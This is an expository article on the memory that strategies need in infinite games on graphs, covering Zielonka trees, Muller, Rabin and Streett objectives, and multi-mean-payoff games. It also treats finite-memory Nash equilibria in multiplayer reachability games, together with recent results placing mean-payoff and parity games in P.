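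OpenAI published quasipolynomial algorithms at about the same time, as part of a release on 6 October. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that an AI model had solved 372 open problems in the release's 722 manuscripts. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the release, has an entry for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. OpenAI's algorithms rely on the fact that raising any input to the game maps never lowers an output, a property that Soleymani and Farina's algorithm does not need.

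### Mean-payoff games in polynomial time

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the problem of optimising a linear function under linear constraints. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic operations in such an algorithm depends only on how many input numbers there are, while older polynomial algorithms perform more operations when those numbers have more digits.

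An older translation turns parity and mean-payoff games into linear programs, but its coefficients grow exponentially. It is therefore efficient only if every arithmetic operation counts as one step, however long the numbers are, so linear programming alone does not settle the complexity of these games.

Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, use the central search procedure of OpenAI's algorithm to compute fixed points, instead of translating the game into a linear program. This gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for deterministic mean-payoff games that finds the exact values and optimal positional strategies for both players. Deterministic mean-payoff games are therefore in P and, by the translation above, so are parity games.

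Their algorithm first chooses $\beta$ so close to 1 that every optimal pair of positional strategies for the discounted game is also optimal for the mean payoff. It then solves the discounted game by keeping one positional strategy for each player and computing what each strategy guarantees against the best reply. In the mean-payoff version of the example, if both players' initial strategies are to stay where they are, Max guarantees at least 1 and Min holds Max to at most 3, so the value lies between 1 and 3. Each round solves one fixed-point equation and switches edges where doing so improves a player's guarantee, which at least halves the largest gap between the two guarantees.

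Positional play ensures that repeated halving eventually brings the gap to zero, although halving alone does not guarantee this. Each guarantee is the payoff of some pair of positional strategies, and such a pair produces a path followed by a cycle. Its payoff is therefore a sum, with small whole-number coefficients, of entries from a fixed list of polynomial length. Lu and colleagues show that the nonzero differences between such sums lie in only polynomially many ranges of magnitude, and that halving takes the gap through each range in polynomially many rounds. Once the gap is smaller than every range, it must be zero. The mean payoffs of the two remaining strategies are then the values of the original game. Because the chosen $\beta$ can be extremely close to 1, it is essential that the number of operations does not grow as $\beta$ approaches 1.

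The paper considers games in which some vertices belong to neither player, and the token moves from them at random with given probabilities. Both players still have optimal positional strategies. For an arena of size $N$ with $k$ random vertices, the paper's algorithm takes $N^{O(2^k)}$ operations, which is polynomial for any fixed $k$ but grows very fast with $k$.

The most studied games with random vertices are simple stochastic games, in which Max wants to maximise the probability of reaching a target and Min wants to minimise it. These games can have any number of random vertices, so the bound above does not put them in P. On the way to their main theorem, Lu and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can find approximate fixed points of any map that never increases distances, in time polynomial in the dimension and the number of digits of accuracy. Soleymani and Farina had already explained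 that such an algorithm would give a polynomial algorithm for simple stochastic games and, through known reductions, for mean-payoff and parity games with random vertices. Together, the two papers put all of these games in P. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information among that week's results.

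## How much memory is needed when positional play fails, and what does it cost?

Another arena has a hub $h$ and two outer vertices, $b$ and $c$. The player owns the hub and can move from it to either outer vertex. Each outer vertex has one outgoing edge, which leads back to the hub. The player wins if the token visits both $b$ and $c$ infinitely often. As in the game with two loops, every positional strategy loses and one bit of memory is enough to win.

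The machine has two states, "$b$ next" and "$c$ next", named for the vertex the player goes to from the hub. Reading $b$ switches it to "$c$ next", reading $c$ switches it to "$b$ next", and reading $h$ leaves the state unchanged.

Winning other zero-sum games takes far more than one bit of memory, and some require infinitely many states. The memory needed to win a game is only loosely related to how hard the game is to solve. Solving Rabin games is NP-complete even though the Rabin player can win positionally, while some games that require infinite memory are solvable in polynomial time.

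### Building the memory into the arena

Building a machine into the arena turns its strategies into positional ones, as the first section explained. If the machine has memory states $M$ and update function $\alpha_U$, every edge $v \to w$ of an arena $V$ gives the product $V \times M$, for each state $m$, an edge

$$(v,m) \to (w, \alpha_U(m,v)).$$

This works because the machine is deterministic, so every play from $v_0$ in the original arena matches exactly one play from $(v_0,m_0)$ in the product, and vice versa. A positional strategy on the product picks a successor for every pair $(v,m)$, which is exactly what a next-move function does.

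In the hub example the product has six vertices, and the winning positional strategy repeats the cycle

$$(h, b\text{ next}) \to (b, b\text{ next}) \to (h, c\text{ next}) \to (c, c\text{ next}) \to (h, b\text{ next}).$$

Bertrand and colleagues use the product to transfer theorems from one objective to another. The token visits $b$ and $c$ infinitely often exactly when the product play visits $(c, c\text{ next})$ infinitely often. The second condition is a Büchi objective, for which positional strategies suffice. Two memory states are therefore enough whenever a player must visit two sets infinitely often, even against an opponent, and an algorithm can find the winner by solving a Büchi game on an arena twice the size. For $k$ sets, $k$ memory states are enough, and the algorithm still runs in polynomial time.

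The product can also be much larger than the arena. In *Generalised Reachability Games* (2026), the player has to visit each of $k$ targets at least once. A machine that records the set of targets visited so far turns this into an ordinary reachability game. The machine needs $2^k - 1$ states, because the complete set doesn't need its own state. For the opponent, $\binom{k}{\lfloor k/2 \rfloor}$ states are enough. With ten targets, this is 1,023 states for the player and 252 for the opponent.

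The opponent needs fewer memory states because they are never worse off when the token has visited fewer targets. They can play as if it had visited more targets than it has, as long as they would still win in that case. One memory state can then stand for a chain of sets of visited targets, each containing the one before, and 252 chains cover all the subsets of ten targets.

### The exact memory for a Muller objective

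A Muller objective can list sets of colours instead of sets of vertices. Some or all vertices then have a colour, and the player wins if the set of colours that occur infinitely often is on the list. In the hub example, $b$ and $c$ are the colours and $\{b,c\}$ is the only winning set.

Dziembowski, Jurdziński and Walukiewicz, in *How Much Memory is Needed to Win Infinite Games?* (1997), found the exact amount of memory for every Muller objective. They read it off a tree that Zielonka had introduced. The root is the set of all colours. If a set in the tree is winning, its children are its largest losing subsets, and if it is losing, its children are its largest winning subsets. The tree stops where no such subsets exist. We then assign numbers from the leaves upwards:

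- A leaf gets 1.
- A winning set with children gets the sum of their numbers.
- A losing set with children gets the largest of their numbers.

The number at the root is the memory that the player needs. In the hub example the root $\{b,c\}$ is winning and its children are $\{b\}$ and $\{c\}$, so the number is $1+1=2$. An example from *On the size of good-for-games Rabin automata* (2022) has colours $a$, $b$, $c$ and winning sets $\{a,b\}$, $\{a,c\}$ and $\{b\}$:

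| Set | Status | Children | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{a,b,c\}$ | losing | $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,c\}$ | $\max(1,2) = 2$ |
| $\{a,b\}$ | winning | $\{a\}$ | 1 |
| $\{a,c\}$ | winning | $\{a\}$ and $\{c\}$ | $1+1=2$ |
| $\{a\}$, $\{c\}$ | losing | none | 1 |

The same tree gives the opponent's memory if we exchange sums and maxima.

The sums come from a strategy that works through the children in turn. Suppose the set of all colours is winning, and let $C_1, \dots, C_k$ be its maximal losing subsets. In mode $i$, the player tries to reach a colour outside $C_i$ and moves to the next mode after reaching one. Where the opponent can prevent the player from reaching such a colour, only colours in $C_i$ occur, and the player follows a winning strategy for that smaller game.

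If the modes keep changing, no $C_i$ contains all the recurring colours. Every losing set is contained in some $C_i$, so the recurring colours form a winning set. If the play stays in one mode forever, the strategy for the smaller game wins. The player has to remember the mode and the state of that mode's strategy, so the total memory is the sum of the strategies' memory sizes.

If the set of all colours is losing, the player has to win with one of the children. The vertices from which this is possible fall into regions, with one child for each region. The player can tell from the current vertex which region the token is in and can reuse the same memory states in every region, so the largest number needed in any one region is enough.

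For the matching lower bound, Dziembowski and colleagues build an arena in which the player repeatedly chooses one of $m$ options, where $m$ is the number at the root. A machine with fewer than $m$ states leaves at least one option unchosen, which the opponent can exploit to win.

For a Rabin objective the number is always 1, and Bertrand and colleagues show that no other Muller objectives have this property. Streett objectives are very different. Horn (2005), in *Streett Games on Finite Graphs*, treats them as a question of fairness: a controller may ignore requests that come up only finitely often, but has to keep granting any request that recurs. Suppose there are $d$ requests $F_1, \dots, F_d$ with separate responses $E_1, \dots, E_d$. The set of all colours is winning, and its largest losing subsets each leave out one response $E_i$. The only child of such a subset also leaves out $F_i$,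 and what remains is a Streett objective with $d-1$ pairs. The numbers therefore multiply to

$$d \cdot (d-1) \cdots 2 \cdot 1 = d!,$$

which for ten pairs is 3,628,800.

### Small arenas that need large memory

A copying game shows that the memory a player needs can be large compared with the arena. The arenas in the lower bound do not show this, because they have roughly as many vertices as the player needs memory states. In each round of the copying game, the opponent answers $d$ yes-or-no questions, and then the player answers the same questions. The player wins if, for each question, the answers the player gives infinitely often are the same as those the opponent gives infinitely often.

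The game has $6d$ vertices and a Streett objective with $4d$ pairs. For each question and each possible answer, one pair requires the player to give that answer infinitely often if the opponent does, and another requires the reverse. The player can win by copying the opponent's latest answers, which takes $2^d$ memory states.

No machine with fewer than $2^d$ states wins. If the opponent gives the same list of answers in every round, then from some round on the player must reply with exactly that list. The state at the start of the player's turn determines the whole reply, so each of the $2^d$ lists requires a different state.

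Dziembowski and colleagues give Muller games with about $2n$ vertices in which the player needs at least $n!$ memory states to win. The opponent and the player take turns naming numbers from 1 to $n$ forever, with the opponent going first. The player wins if the largest number the player names infinitely often equals how many different numbers the opponent names infinitely often.

The player can win by keeping all $n$ numbers in a list, with the most recently named first. When the opponent names a number, the player answers with its position in the list and then moves it to the front. Here are three moves for $n=3$:

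| List before | Opponent names | Player answers | List after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 2 | 3, 1, 2 |

If the opponent names only $j$ numbers infinitely often, those numbers eventually fill the first $j$ places in the list. After that, no answer is larger than $j$, and the answer is $j$ whenever the opponent names the one of them named least recently. Yuri Gurevich and Leo Harrington had used this list, called the latest appearance record, as memory for Muller games in general. The list has $n!$ possible orders.

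The proof that the player needs this much memory is by induction on $n$. Take a winning machine and restrict it to a set of states that it never leaves and in which every state can be reached from every other. If we forbid the opponent to name some number $i$, the game becomes the one for $n-1$ numbers. By induction, the machine has a loop through at least $(n-1)!$ states on which the opponent names every number except $i$. The player never answers $n$ on this loop, because otherwise the opponent could win by repeating the loop forever.

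Suppose the loops for two different forbidden numbers shared a state. The opponent could switch between them forever and keep naming all $n$ numbers, while the player would never answer $n$. The $n$ loops therefore share no states, so the machine has at least $n \cdot (n-1)! = n!$ states.

### A game that no finite memory wins

Suppose a single player controls both vertices, $a$ and $b$, of an arena. The loop at $a$ has weight $(2,0)$, the loop at $b$ has weight $(0,2)$, and the edges between the vertices have weight $(0,0)$. The player wants a long-run average of at least 1 in both coordinates. *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* (Velner, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2012) uses this game to show that finite memory is not always enough.

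Suppose that in every round the player takes the loop at $a$ $N$ times, crosses to $b$, takes the loop there $N$ times and crosses back. A round has $2N+2$ moves and earns $2N$ in each coordinate, so the average is

$$\frac{2N}{2N+2} = \frac{N}{N+1}.$$

A machine with $K$ states can count far enough for $N = K-1$, which gives an average of $1 - 1/K$ in each coordinate. No machine with $K$ states does better. Any such machine eventually repeats a cycle of at most $2K$ moves, because there are only $2K$ combinations of a vertex and a state. If the cycle stays at one vertex, one of the averages is 0. Otherwise it contains at least two crossings, which earn nothing, and every other move earns 2 in total across the two coordinates. The two averages add up to at most $2 - 2/K$, so the smaller one is at most $1 - 1/K$.

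To reach 1, the player increases $N$ by one every round. After $n$ rounds there have been $n^2 + 3n$ moves, and each coordinate has earned $n^2 + n$, so both averages are $(n+1)/(n+3)$, which tends to 1. One coordinate gets ahead during each round, but round $n+1$ has only $2n+4$ moves, too few to affect the limit. The player has to count to ever larger numbers, so this strategy needs infinite memory.

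The phases must not grow too fast. If every stay at a vertex is much longer than the whole play before it, the averages swing between nearly $(2,0)$ and nearly $(0,2)$. The lower limit is then 0 in both coordinates, and the upper limit is 2 in both. The player can therefore do better than $(1,1)$ when the payoff is defined by upper limits.

### What the memory costs

The table shows how hard it is to decide whether the player can win from a given vertex. "Several averages" means the player has a target for each coordinate of the long-run average.

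| Game | Player's memory | Opponent's memory | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, or one average | none | none | P |
| Rabin, $d$ pairs | none | up to $d!$ states | NP-complete |
| Streett, $d$ pairs | up to $d!$ states | none | coNP-complete |
| Muller, list of colour sets | up to factorial | up to factorial | PSPACE-complete |
| Several averages, lower limits | infinite | none | coNP-complete |
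| Several averages, upper limits | infinite | none | P |

Rabin games are in NP because a positional winning strategy is a certificate. Once the verifier fixes this strategy, only the opponent has choices left. The opponent wins by cycling forever through a part of the graph that, for every $i$, contains a vertex of $E_i$ if it contains one of $F_i$. To look for such a part, the verifier splits the graph into strongly connected components, in which every vertex can reach every other. If a component contains vertices of $F_i$ but none of $E_i$, the verifier deletes its $F_i$ vertices and splits what remains again. The opponent wins if some component with a cycle survives.

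Bertrand and colleagues prove NP-hardness by reducing from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a logical formula. The opponent repeatedly picks a clause, and the player picks a literal (a variable or its negation) from that clause. The player wins if some literal recurs while its negation does not. If an assignment satisfies the formula, the player wins by always picking a literal that the assignment makes true.

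Conversely, if the player can win, they have a positional winning strategy. This strategy cannot pick $x$ in one clause and "not $x$" in another, because the opponent could then win by alternating between the two clauses forever. The player's choices therefore fit a single assignment, which satisfies the formula.

A Streett game is a Rabin game from the opponent's point of view, so deciding whether the Streett player wins is coNP-complete. The Streett player may need exponentially many memory states, as in the copying game, but this does not raise the complexity, because when that player loses, the opponent has a positional strategy that proves it. The complexity depends on the memory of whichever player needs less, provided that the one-player game left after fixing their strategy is easy to solve.

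In Muller games, both players may need large memory, and neither NP nor coNP membership follows. Anuj Dawar and Paul Hunter proved that these games are PSPACE-complete, but the result depends on how the input encodes the objective. Bertrand and colleagues compare several encodings:

| Encoding of the Muller objective | Complexity |
|---|---|
| List of the winning sets of vertices | P |
| Zielonka tree, written out in full | P |
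| List of the winning sets of colours | PSPACE-complete |
| Zielonka tree with equal sets merged | PSPACE-complete |

A set of colours can stand for exponentially many sets of vertices, so a list of colour sets can be much shorter than the matching list of vertex sets. If the input instead gives the full Zielonka tree, the memory needed is no larger than the input, because the tree has at least as many leaves as either player needs memory states. Bertrand and colleagues turn the tree into a machine with one state per branch, whose product with the arena is a parity game. This put solving these games in NP and coNP in 2023, and puts it in P now that parity games are in P. Rabin games stay NP-complete because their input is a short list of pairs, and the tree for $d$ pairs has $d!$ branches.

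Strategies with large memory can still have short descriptions. Dziembowski and colleagues point out that about $n$ small machines running in parallel can maintain the latest appearance record, one for each place in the list. More generally, they prove that if small parallel machines can recognise the winning sets, small parallel machines can also carry out a winning strategy. But such a description does not serve as a certificate, because the verifier has no known way to check it without examining the combined machine's exponentially many states. A polynomial-time method for checking these descriptions would put Muller games in NP, which would make NP equal to PSPACE.

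### Several averages

In games with several averages, the player may need infinite memory, but the opponent never needs any. A positional strategy for the opponent is therefore the certificate for a no answer here too.

With lower limits, the verifier fixes the opponent's strategy and checks in polynomial time whether some set of cycles in one strongly connected component meets every target when mixed in the right proportions. In the two-vertex example, the loops at $a$ and $b$ in equal proportions give $(1,1)$. With finite memory, a single closed walk has to meet the targets, and none does in the example because crossing between the vertices always lowers the average. The answer can therefore depend on whether memory is finite, but Velner and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete in both cases. A player with finite memory may need exponentially many states.

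The hardness proof resembles the one for Rabin games, with the roles exchanged. The player picks a clause and the opponent picks a literal in it, which earns 1 in that literal's coordinate and $-1$ in the coordinate of its negation. The player wants the average in every coordinate to be at least 0. If the formula is satisfiable, the opponent always picks literals that are true under one satisfying assignment. At least one of these literals is picked a positive fraction of the time in the long run, and the average in the coordinate of its negation is negative because the opponent never picks that negation. If the formula is not satisfiable, every positional strategy of the opponent picks some $x$ in one clause and "not $x$" in another, and the player keeps every average at 0 by alternating between the two clauses.

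With upper limits, a player who can meet each target separately from every vertex can meet all of them in one play. The player pursues the first target until its average is close enough, then the second for long enough to outweigh everything before, and so on in rotation with ever smaller errors. The algorithm solves a single-average game for each coordinate, deletes every vertex from which the opponent can stop the player from meeting some target, and repeats until nothing changes. Bertrand and colleagues count at most $|V| \cdot k$ such games for $k$ coordinates. Since single-average games are now in P, games with several averages under upper limits are too, even though the player may need infinite memory to win them.

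Bertrand and colleagues show that with five or more coordinates, it is undecidable whether a player can win when the running totals, rather than the averages, must have a limit superior of at least 0. Yes and no answers therefore can't both have certificates that an algorithm can verify, whatever memory the two players use.

### One machine for every arena

For a Muller objective, the Zielonka tree gives a number of memory states that is enough in every arena. For objectives with several averages, no single number is enough in every arena, even when finite memory suffices, because a target of $1 - 1/K$ in the two-vertex example requires $K$ states.

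*Games Where You Can Play Optimally with Arena-Independent Finite Memory* (2020) adapts Gimbert and Zielonka's conditions for positional play to finite memory, with one memory machine that works in every arena. The adapted conditions compare continuations of a play only after histories that lead the machine to the same state. Patricia Bouyer, Mickael Randour and Pierre Vandenhove later proved that the win-or-lose objectives for which both players can play optimally with such a machine are exactly the $\omega$-regular ones, as *Transition-based vs stated-based acceptance for automata over infinite words* (2025) reports.

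A memory machine that must work in every arena can read only colours, because different arenas have different vertices. Its number of states is called chromatic memory. According to *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later* (2022), Kopczyński gave an algorithm for the least chromatic memory and conjectured that it always equals the least general memory. Casares refuted the conjecture in *On the Minimisation of Transition-Based Rabin Automata* (2021), and also proved that deciding whether a Muller objective has chromatic memory at most $k$ is NP-complete.

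Suppose the colours are the nodes of a graph, and the player wins if exactly two colours appear infinitely often and an edge joins them. The Zielonka tree gives a general memory of 2 however large the graph is, because each edge is a winning set with two losing children and the root takes the maximum over the edges.

For a machine that reads only colours, let $q_x$ be a state that the machine keeps returning to as it reads the colour $x$ repeatedly. If an edge joins $x$ and $y$ but $q_x = q_y$, we can build an arena in which the player repeatedly chooses between a cycle of $x$'s and a cycle of $y$'s, each of the right length to bring the machine back to that state. A player using this machine always makes the same choice and loses, although alternating would win.

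Colours joined by an edge therefore need different states. The machine needs at least as many states as the graph's chromatic number, which is the smallest number of labels needed to give joined nodes different labels. That many states are also enough, because the machine only has to remember the label of the last colour it read. Computing the chromatic number is NP-hard.

The least general memory seems harder to handle, because the machine may depend on the arena and there are infinitely many arenas. For $\omega$-regular objectives, nobody knew whether any algorithm could compute it until 2025. *The memory of ω-regular and BC(Σ₂⁰) objectives* (Casares and Ohlmann, 2025) showed that deciding whether it is at most $k$ is in NP, given a deterministic parity automaton for the objective. The certificate is another automaton, at most $k$ times as large, whose states are divided into $k$ groups.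 It must be possible to add silent transitions that rank the states within each group without making the automaton accept any new sequence. For $k=1$, this is the criterion for positional objectives.

Casares and Ohlmann also prove that an $\omega$-regular objective needs the same amount of memory over finite and infinite arenas. If two such objectives need $k_1$ and $k_2$ states, and at least one does not depend on any finite beginning of the play, then their union needs at most $k_1 k_2$ states. Checking single-player arenas is enough for positional objectives, but not for objectives that need more than one state.

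## Why do equilibria need memory even when winning does not?

In a reachability game between two opponents, a player who can win can do so with a positional strategy. With more players, some equilibria need memory even when every player has a reachability objective, and there is an example with only six vertices.

Player 1 owns $v_0$ and can move to $v_1$ or $w$. Player 2 owns $v_1$ and can move to $t$ or $w$. Player 3 owns $w$ and can move to $t_1$ or $t_2$. Once the token reaches $t$, $t_1$ or $t_2$, it stays there forever. Player 1 wants to reach $t_1$, Player 2 wants to reach $t_2$, and Player 3 wants to reach $t$.

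Player 3 wins only on the play $v_0 v_1 t$, which Players 1 and 2 both lose. They will stick to it only if leaving it does not help them. Player 3 never moves on this play, but can influence the others through the move at $w$.

No positional choice at $w$ works. If Player 3 always moves to $t_1$, Player 1 can go to $w$ and win, and if Player 3 always moves to $t_2$, Player 2 can do the same. Choosing at random does not help either, because at least one of Players 1 and 2 then has a positive chance of winning by going to $w$, instead of a certain loss.

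One bit of memory is enough. Player 3's machine has the states "Player 1 left" and "Player 2 left". It starts in "Player 1 left" and switches when it reads $v_1$.

| History | State on reaching $w$ | Player 3 moves to | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_0 w$ | Player 1 left | $t_2$ | Player 2 |
| $v_0 v_1 w$ | Player 2 left | $t_1$ | Player 1 |

Whoever leaves the play still loses, so $v_0 v_1 t$ is now the outcome of a Nash equilibrium.

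Both threats are positional. In the zero-sum game of everyone against Player 1, the coalition wins by always going to $t_2$, and in the game against Player 2, the coalition wins by always going to $t_1$. A strategy in an equilibrium may have to deter several players, not just beat one opponent, and the positional strategies that deter them can choose different moves at the same vertex.

Of the game's eight positional profiles, the two that produce $v_0 v_1 t$ are not equilibria, and the other six are equilibria in which Player 1 or Player 2 wins. So the players need memory for an equilibrium in which Player 3 wins, though not for an equilibrium to exist.

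### Following the play and remembering who left

Memory also serves a simpler purpose, keeping track of an agreed play that passes through the same vertex more than once. *Arena-independent Memory Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Reachability Games* (Main, 2023) gives a four-player game in which memory serves both purposes. Players 1 and 2 can both win only if the token goes out along $v_0 v_1 v_2 t_1$, comes back the same way, and then moves from $v_0$ to $t_2$. Player 1 owns $v_0$ and has to move to $v_1$ the first time and to $t_2$ the second time. No positional profile can produce this play, because its players always make the same move from a given vertex.

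Players 3 and 4 own $v_1$ and $v_2$ and lose on this play. Each can leave the play by moving to $v_3$, another of Player 1's vertices, from which Player 1 can send the token to Player 3's target or Player 4's target. As in the six-vertex game, Player 1 has to remember where the token came from and send it to the other player's target.

### The follow-and-punish construction

The same idea gives equilibria in a large class of games. If the agreed play in an $n$-player game is a lasso with $\ell$ positions (the finite path plus one round of the cycle), every player runs a machine with one state for each position and one state "punish $i$" for each player $i$.

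In the state for position $k$, the token should be at the $k$-th vertex of the lasso. If it is, the owner of that vertex makes the agreed move, and the machine goes to the state for the next position. After the last position, the machine returns to the state for the start of the cycle.

If the token is anywhere else, the owner of the previous vertex, player $i$, must have deviated from the play. The machine then switches permanently to the state "punish $i$". Starting at this unexpected vertex, the other players follow a strategy that is optimal for them in the zero-sum game of everyone else against $i$.

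If the punishing strategies are positional, this takes

$$\ell + n$$

memory states. If the strategy against player $i$ needs $m_i$ states, it takes $\ell + m_1 + \dots + m_n$. The result is an equilibrium as long as no player, by leaving the play at any point, could get more against all the others than the play already gives.

In reachability games we can bound $\ell$ by cutting out every cycle between consecutive first visits to players' targets. The shortened play still visits the same targets, and it passes through no new vertices where a player might want to deviate. It has at most $n$ stretches of at most $N$ positions each, where $N$ is the number of vertices, so $nN + n$ states are enough.

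For parity and mean-payoff objectives, the construction also proves that an equilibrium exists. If each player follows a positional strategy that is optimal against all the others together, the outcome is a lasso with at most $N$ positions, and each player's payoff is at least their coalition value at every vertex along it. The others punish a player who leaves the lasso at a vertex $v$, so that player gets at most their coalition value at $v$ and gains nothing by leaving. Each player needs at most $N + n$ memory states.

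### From two-player games to many players

*Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games* (Le Roux and Pauly, 2016) generalizes this argument beyond parity and mean payoff. For each player $i$ and each play $\rho$, it defines a threshold game, in which $i$ plays against everyone else and wins if the result is strictly better for $i$ than $\rho$. Roughly, if there is a single number $m$ such that one side has a winning strategy with at most $m$ bits of memory in every threshold game, then the multiplayer game has a finite-memory Nash equilibrium.

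The bound must also hold for the threshold games that start after any finite history. The players can have different kinds of preferences, because the conditions apply to each player separately. For example, one player might have a Muller objective, while another must satisfy a parity condition and keep a running total of rewards from ever dropping below zero. The proofs are constructive, so they give a memory bound and an algorithm.

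Without a single bound $m$, a finite-memory equilibrium may not exist. In the one-player arena from the previous section, reaching an average of 1 in both coordinates requires infinite memory. If the payoff is the smaller of the two averages, finite memory suffices for every threshold game, but no single bound works for all of them. An equilibrium in a one-player game is an optimal strategy, so this game has no finite-memory equilibrium.

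The equilibrium that the theorem provides is not always good. In an example from Le Roux and Pauly, Player 1 owns $a$ and Player 2 owns $b$. Both players most prefer that the token go back and forth between $a$ and $b$ forever, but Player 1 can end the game at $x$ and Player 2 can end it at $y$. Player 1 prefers $x$ to $y$, and Player 2 prefers $y$ to $x$.

If Player 1 goes to $b$, a hostile Player 2 could move to $y$, so Player 1 gets the best guarantee by moving to $x$ immediately. The construction returns the equilibrium in which Player 1 does this. Going back and forth forever is also an equilibrium, and it is better for both players.

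### Memory that depends only on the number of players

The machine in the follow-and-punish construction stores the whole play, so it grows with the arena. Main found that for some objectives this is unnecessary, because the other players can ignore many deviations. Starting from any equilibrium, Main constructs another one with these memory sizes, where $N$ is again the number of vertices:

| Objectives | States that are enough for each player | What the new equilibrium preserves |
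|---|---|---|
| Reachability | $n^2$ | The same players win. |
| Shortest path | $n^2 + 2n$ | No player pays more. |
| Safety | $n^2 + 2n$ | Every winner still wins. |
| Büchi | $N + n^2 + n$ | Every winner still wins. |
| Co-Büchi | $N + 2n$ | Every winner still wins. |

In a shortest-path game, each edge has a cost, and each player wants to minimise the total cost before first reaching their target. The bounds for reachability, shortest-path and safety games hold even in infinite arenas.

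For reachability, Main first shortens the play as above. No vertex occurs twice within a stretch, so the number of the stretch and the current vertex determine the next move. The machine stores only this number and which losing player last moved from a vertex of the stretch. While the token is on the current stretch, everyone continues along it, even if somebody has skipped ahead or gone back. At any other vertex, the machine stops updating, and the other players punish the stored player until the token returns.

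This deters a losing player $i$ because the token never reaches a dangerous vertex, meaning one from which $i$ could force a win against all the others. The agreed play contains no dangerous vertices, because $i$ would have deviated from the original equilibrium at any such vertex. Player $i$ cannot move the token to a dangerous vertex from one that is not dangerous, since the first vertex would then be dangerous too. The others never move it to a dangerous vertex either, whether they are following the agreed play or punishing $i$. The targets of $i$ are themselves dangerous, so the token never reaches them.

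The machine has one state for each pair of a losing player and a stretch. In the six-vertex game, Players 1 and 2 lose and there is one stretch, so the formula gives two states, and the resulting machine is the one in the table above. With $s$ winners there are at most $s$ stretches, so if $s$ is between 1 and $n-1$, the number of states is at most

$$(n - s) \cdot s \le \frac{n^2}{4}.$$

If everyone wins or everyone loses, $n$ states are enough. With ten players, at most 25 states are needed, however large the arena is. For the same players and 1,000 vertices, the bound $nN + n$ gives 10,010 states.

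With one winner, $n-1$ states may be necessary. Suppose the agreed play passes through vertices $v_1, \dots, v_{n-1}$, owned by Players 1 to $n-1$, and ends at a target of Player $n$. Each of the first $n-1$ players can leave this play by moving to $w$, where Player $n$ chooses among ends $e_1, \dots, e_{n-1}$. Each $e_i$ is a target for Players 1 to $n-1$ except Player $i$. Player $n$ then has to answer a deviation by Player $i$ with $e_i$, which takes $n-1$ different moves from the same vertex. For $n = 3$ this is the six-vertex game again.

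Shortest-path games need more states because a player who will reach their target anyway may still want to reach it at a lower cost. In one of Main's examples, the agreed play has a cost of 5 for every player. Player 1 can leave this play by moving to a vertex of Player 2, who can send the token back to a later vertex of the agreed play. If the others then resumed the agreed play, Player 1's cost would be only 3. They therefore have to keep punishing Player 1 after the token returns, which takes one additional state per player.

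For Büchi objectives, no memory bound that depends only on the number of players exists, even for two players. In Main's example, Player 2 owns $v_1, \dots, v_{p+2}$ and Player 1 owns $w_1, \dots, w_p$. The token starts at $v_1$. From $v_q$ with $q \le p$, Player 2 can move to $w_q$ or give up by moving to $v_{p+2}$. From $w_q$, Player 1 can move forward to $v_{q+1}$ or back to any of $v_1, \dots, v_q$. Once the token reaches $v_{p+1}$ or $v_{p+2}$, it stays there. Player 2 wants it to end up at $v_{p+1}$, and Player 1 wants it to stay among the other vertices forever.

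Player 2 can prevent Player 1 from winning by giving up immediately, so "always give up" is a positional punishment. But to win in an equilibrium, Player 2 has to keep moving forward as long as Player 1 does, and give up when Player 1 goes back.

Suppose that on the agreed play Player 2's machine is in the same state when the token arrives at $v_q$ and later at $v_r$, with $q < r$. Player 1 can then move back to $v_q$ instead of going to $v_r$. Player 2's machine is in the same state as when the token first arrived at $v_q$, so it repeats its earlier moves, and Player 1 can repeat this loop forever and win. In an equilibrium that Player 2 wins, the machine must therefore be in a different state at each of $v_1, \dots, v_{p+1}$. If the agreed play contains detours, the same argument works with the last arrival at each vertex. Player 2 therefore needs at least $p+1$ states, which is half the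 number of vertices.

### When a positional equilibrium exists

All of these bounds are on the memory needed to preserve the winners of a given equilibrium. If any equilibrium will do, much less memory may be enough, and sometimes none is needed. *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* (Alluwaym, Main and Schewe, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a stationary (memoryless, possibly randomised) equilibrium in every game with reachability and safety objectives. The algorithm also covers Muller objectives, such as Büchi and co-Büchi, in which every winning set either stays winning when we add vertices or stays winning when we remove them.

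The algorithm begins with a strongly connected part of the arena that the token cannot leave. If everyone moves at random there, the token visits every vertex of that part with probability 1, which determines who wins. Before choosing random moves, the algorithm checks whether some player who would otherwise lose could win by their own moves alone, for example by keeping the token within safe vertices. If so, it fixes those moves.

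The algorithm then works backwards. If the owner of a vertex wins from one of its settled successors, the owner moves there. Otherwise the algorithm deletes edges to settled successors from which the owner loses, as long as the vertex keeps at least one edge. If the only remaining edge leads to a settled vertex, the owner takes it. When the algorithm can settle no more vertices this way, the deletions have created a new part that the token cannot leave, and the algorithm starts again from there.

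In the six-vertex game, the three end vertices are settled from the start. Player 3 loses from both successors of $w$, so the algorithm deletes one of the edges, say the one to $t_2$. Player 2 then loses from both successors of $v_1$, so the algorithm deletes one of those edges too. Player 1 moves to $w$ because Player 1 wins from there. The result is a positional equilibrium with the outcome $v_0 w t_1$. Whichever edges the algorithm deletes, it never produces an equilibrium in which Player 3 wins.

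If the token can never leave a target or an unsafe vertex after reaching it, random moves are unnecessary and the algorithm can produce a positional equilibrium. Without this restriction, a positional profile that is an equilibrium from every starting vertex may not exist. Alluwaym and colleagues prove this with six players, $a$ to $f$, who stand in a circle and pass the token to a neighbour. Players $a$, $c$ and $e$ want the token to get further away than their immediate neighbours at some point, while $b$, $d$ and $f$ want it never to do so.

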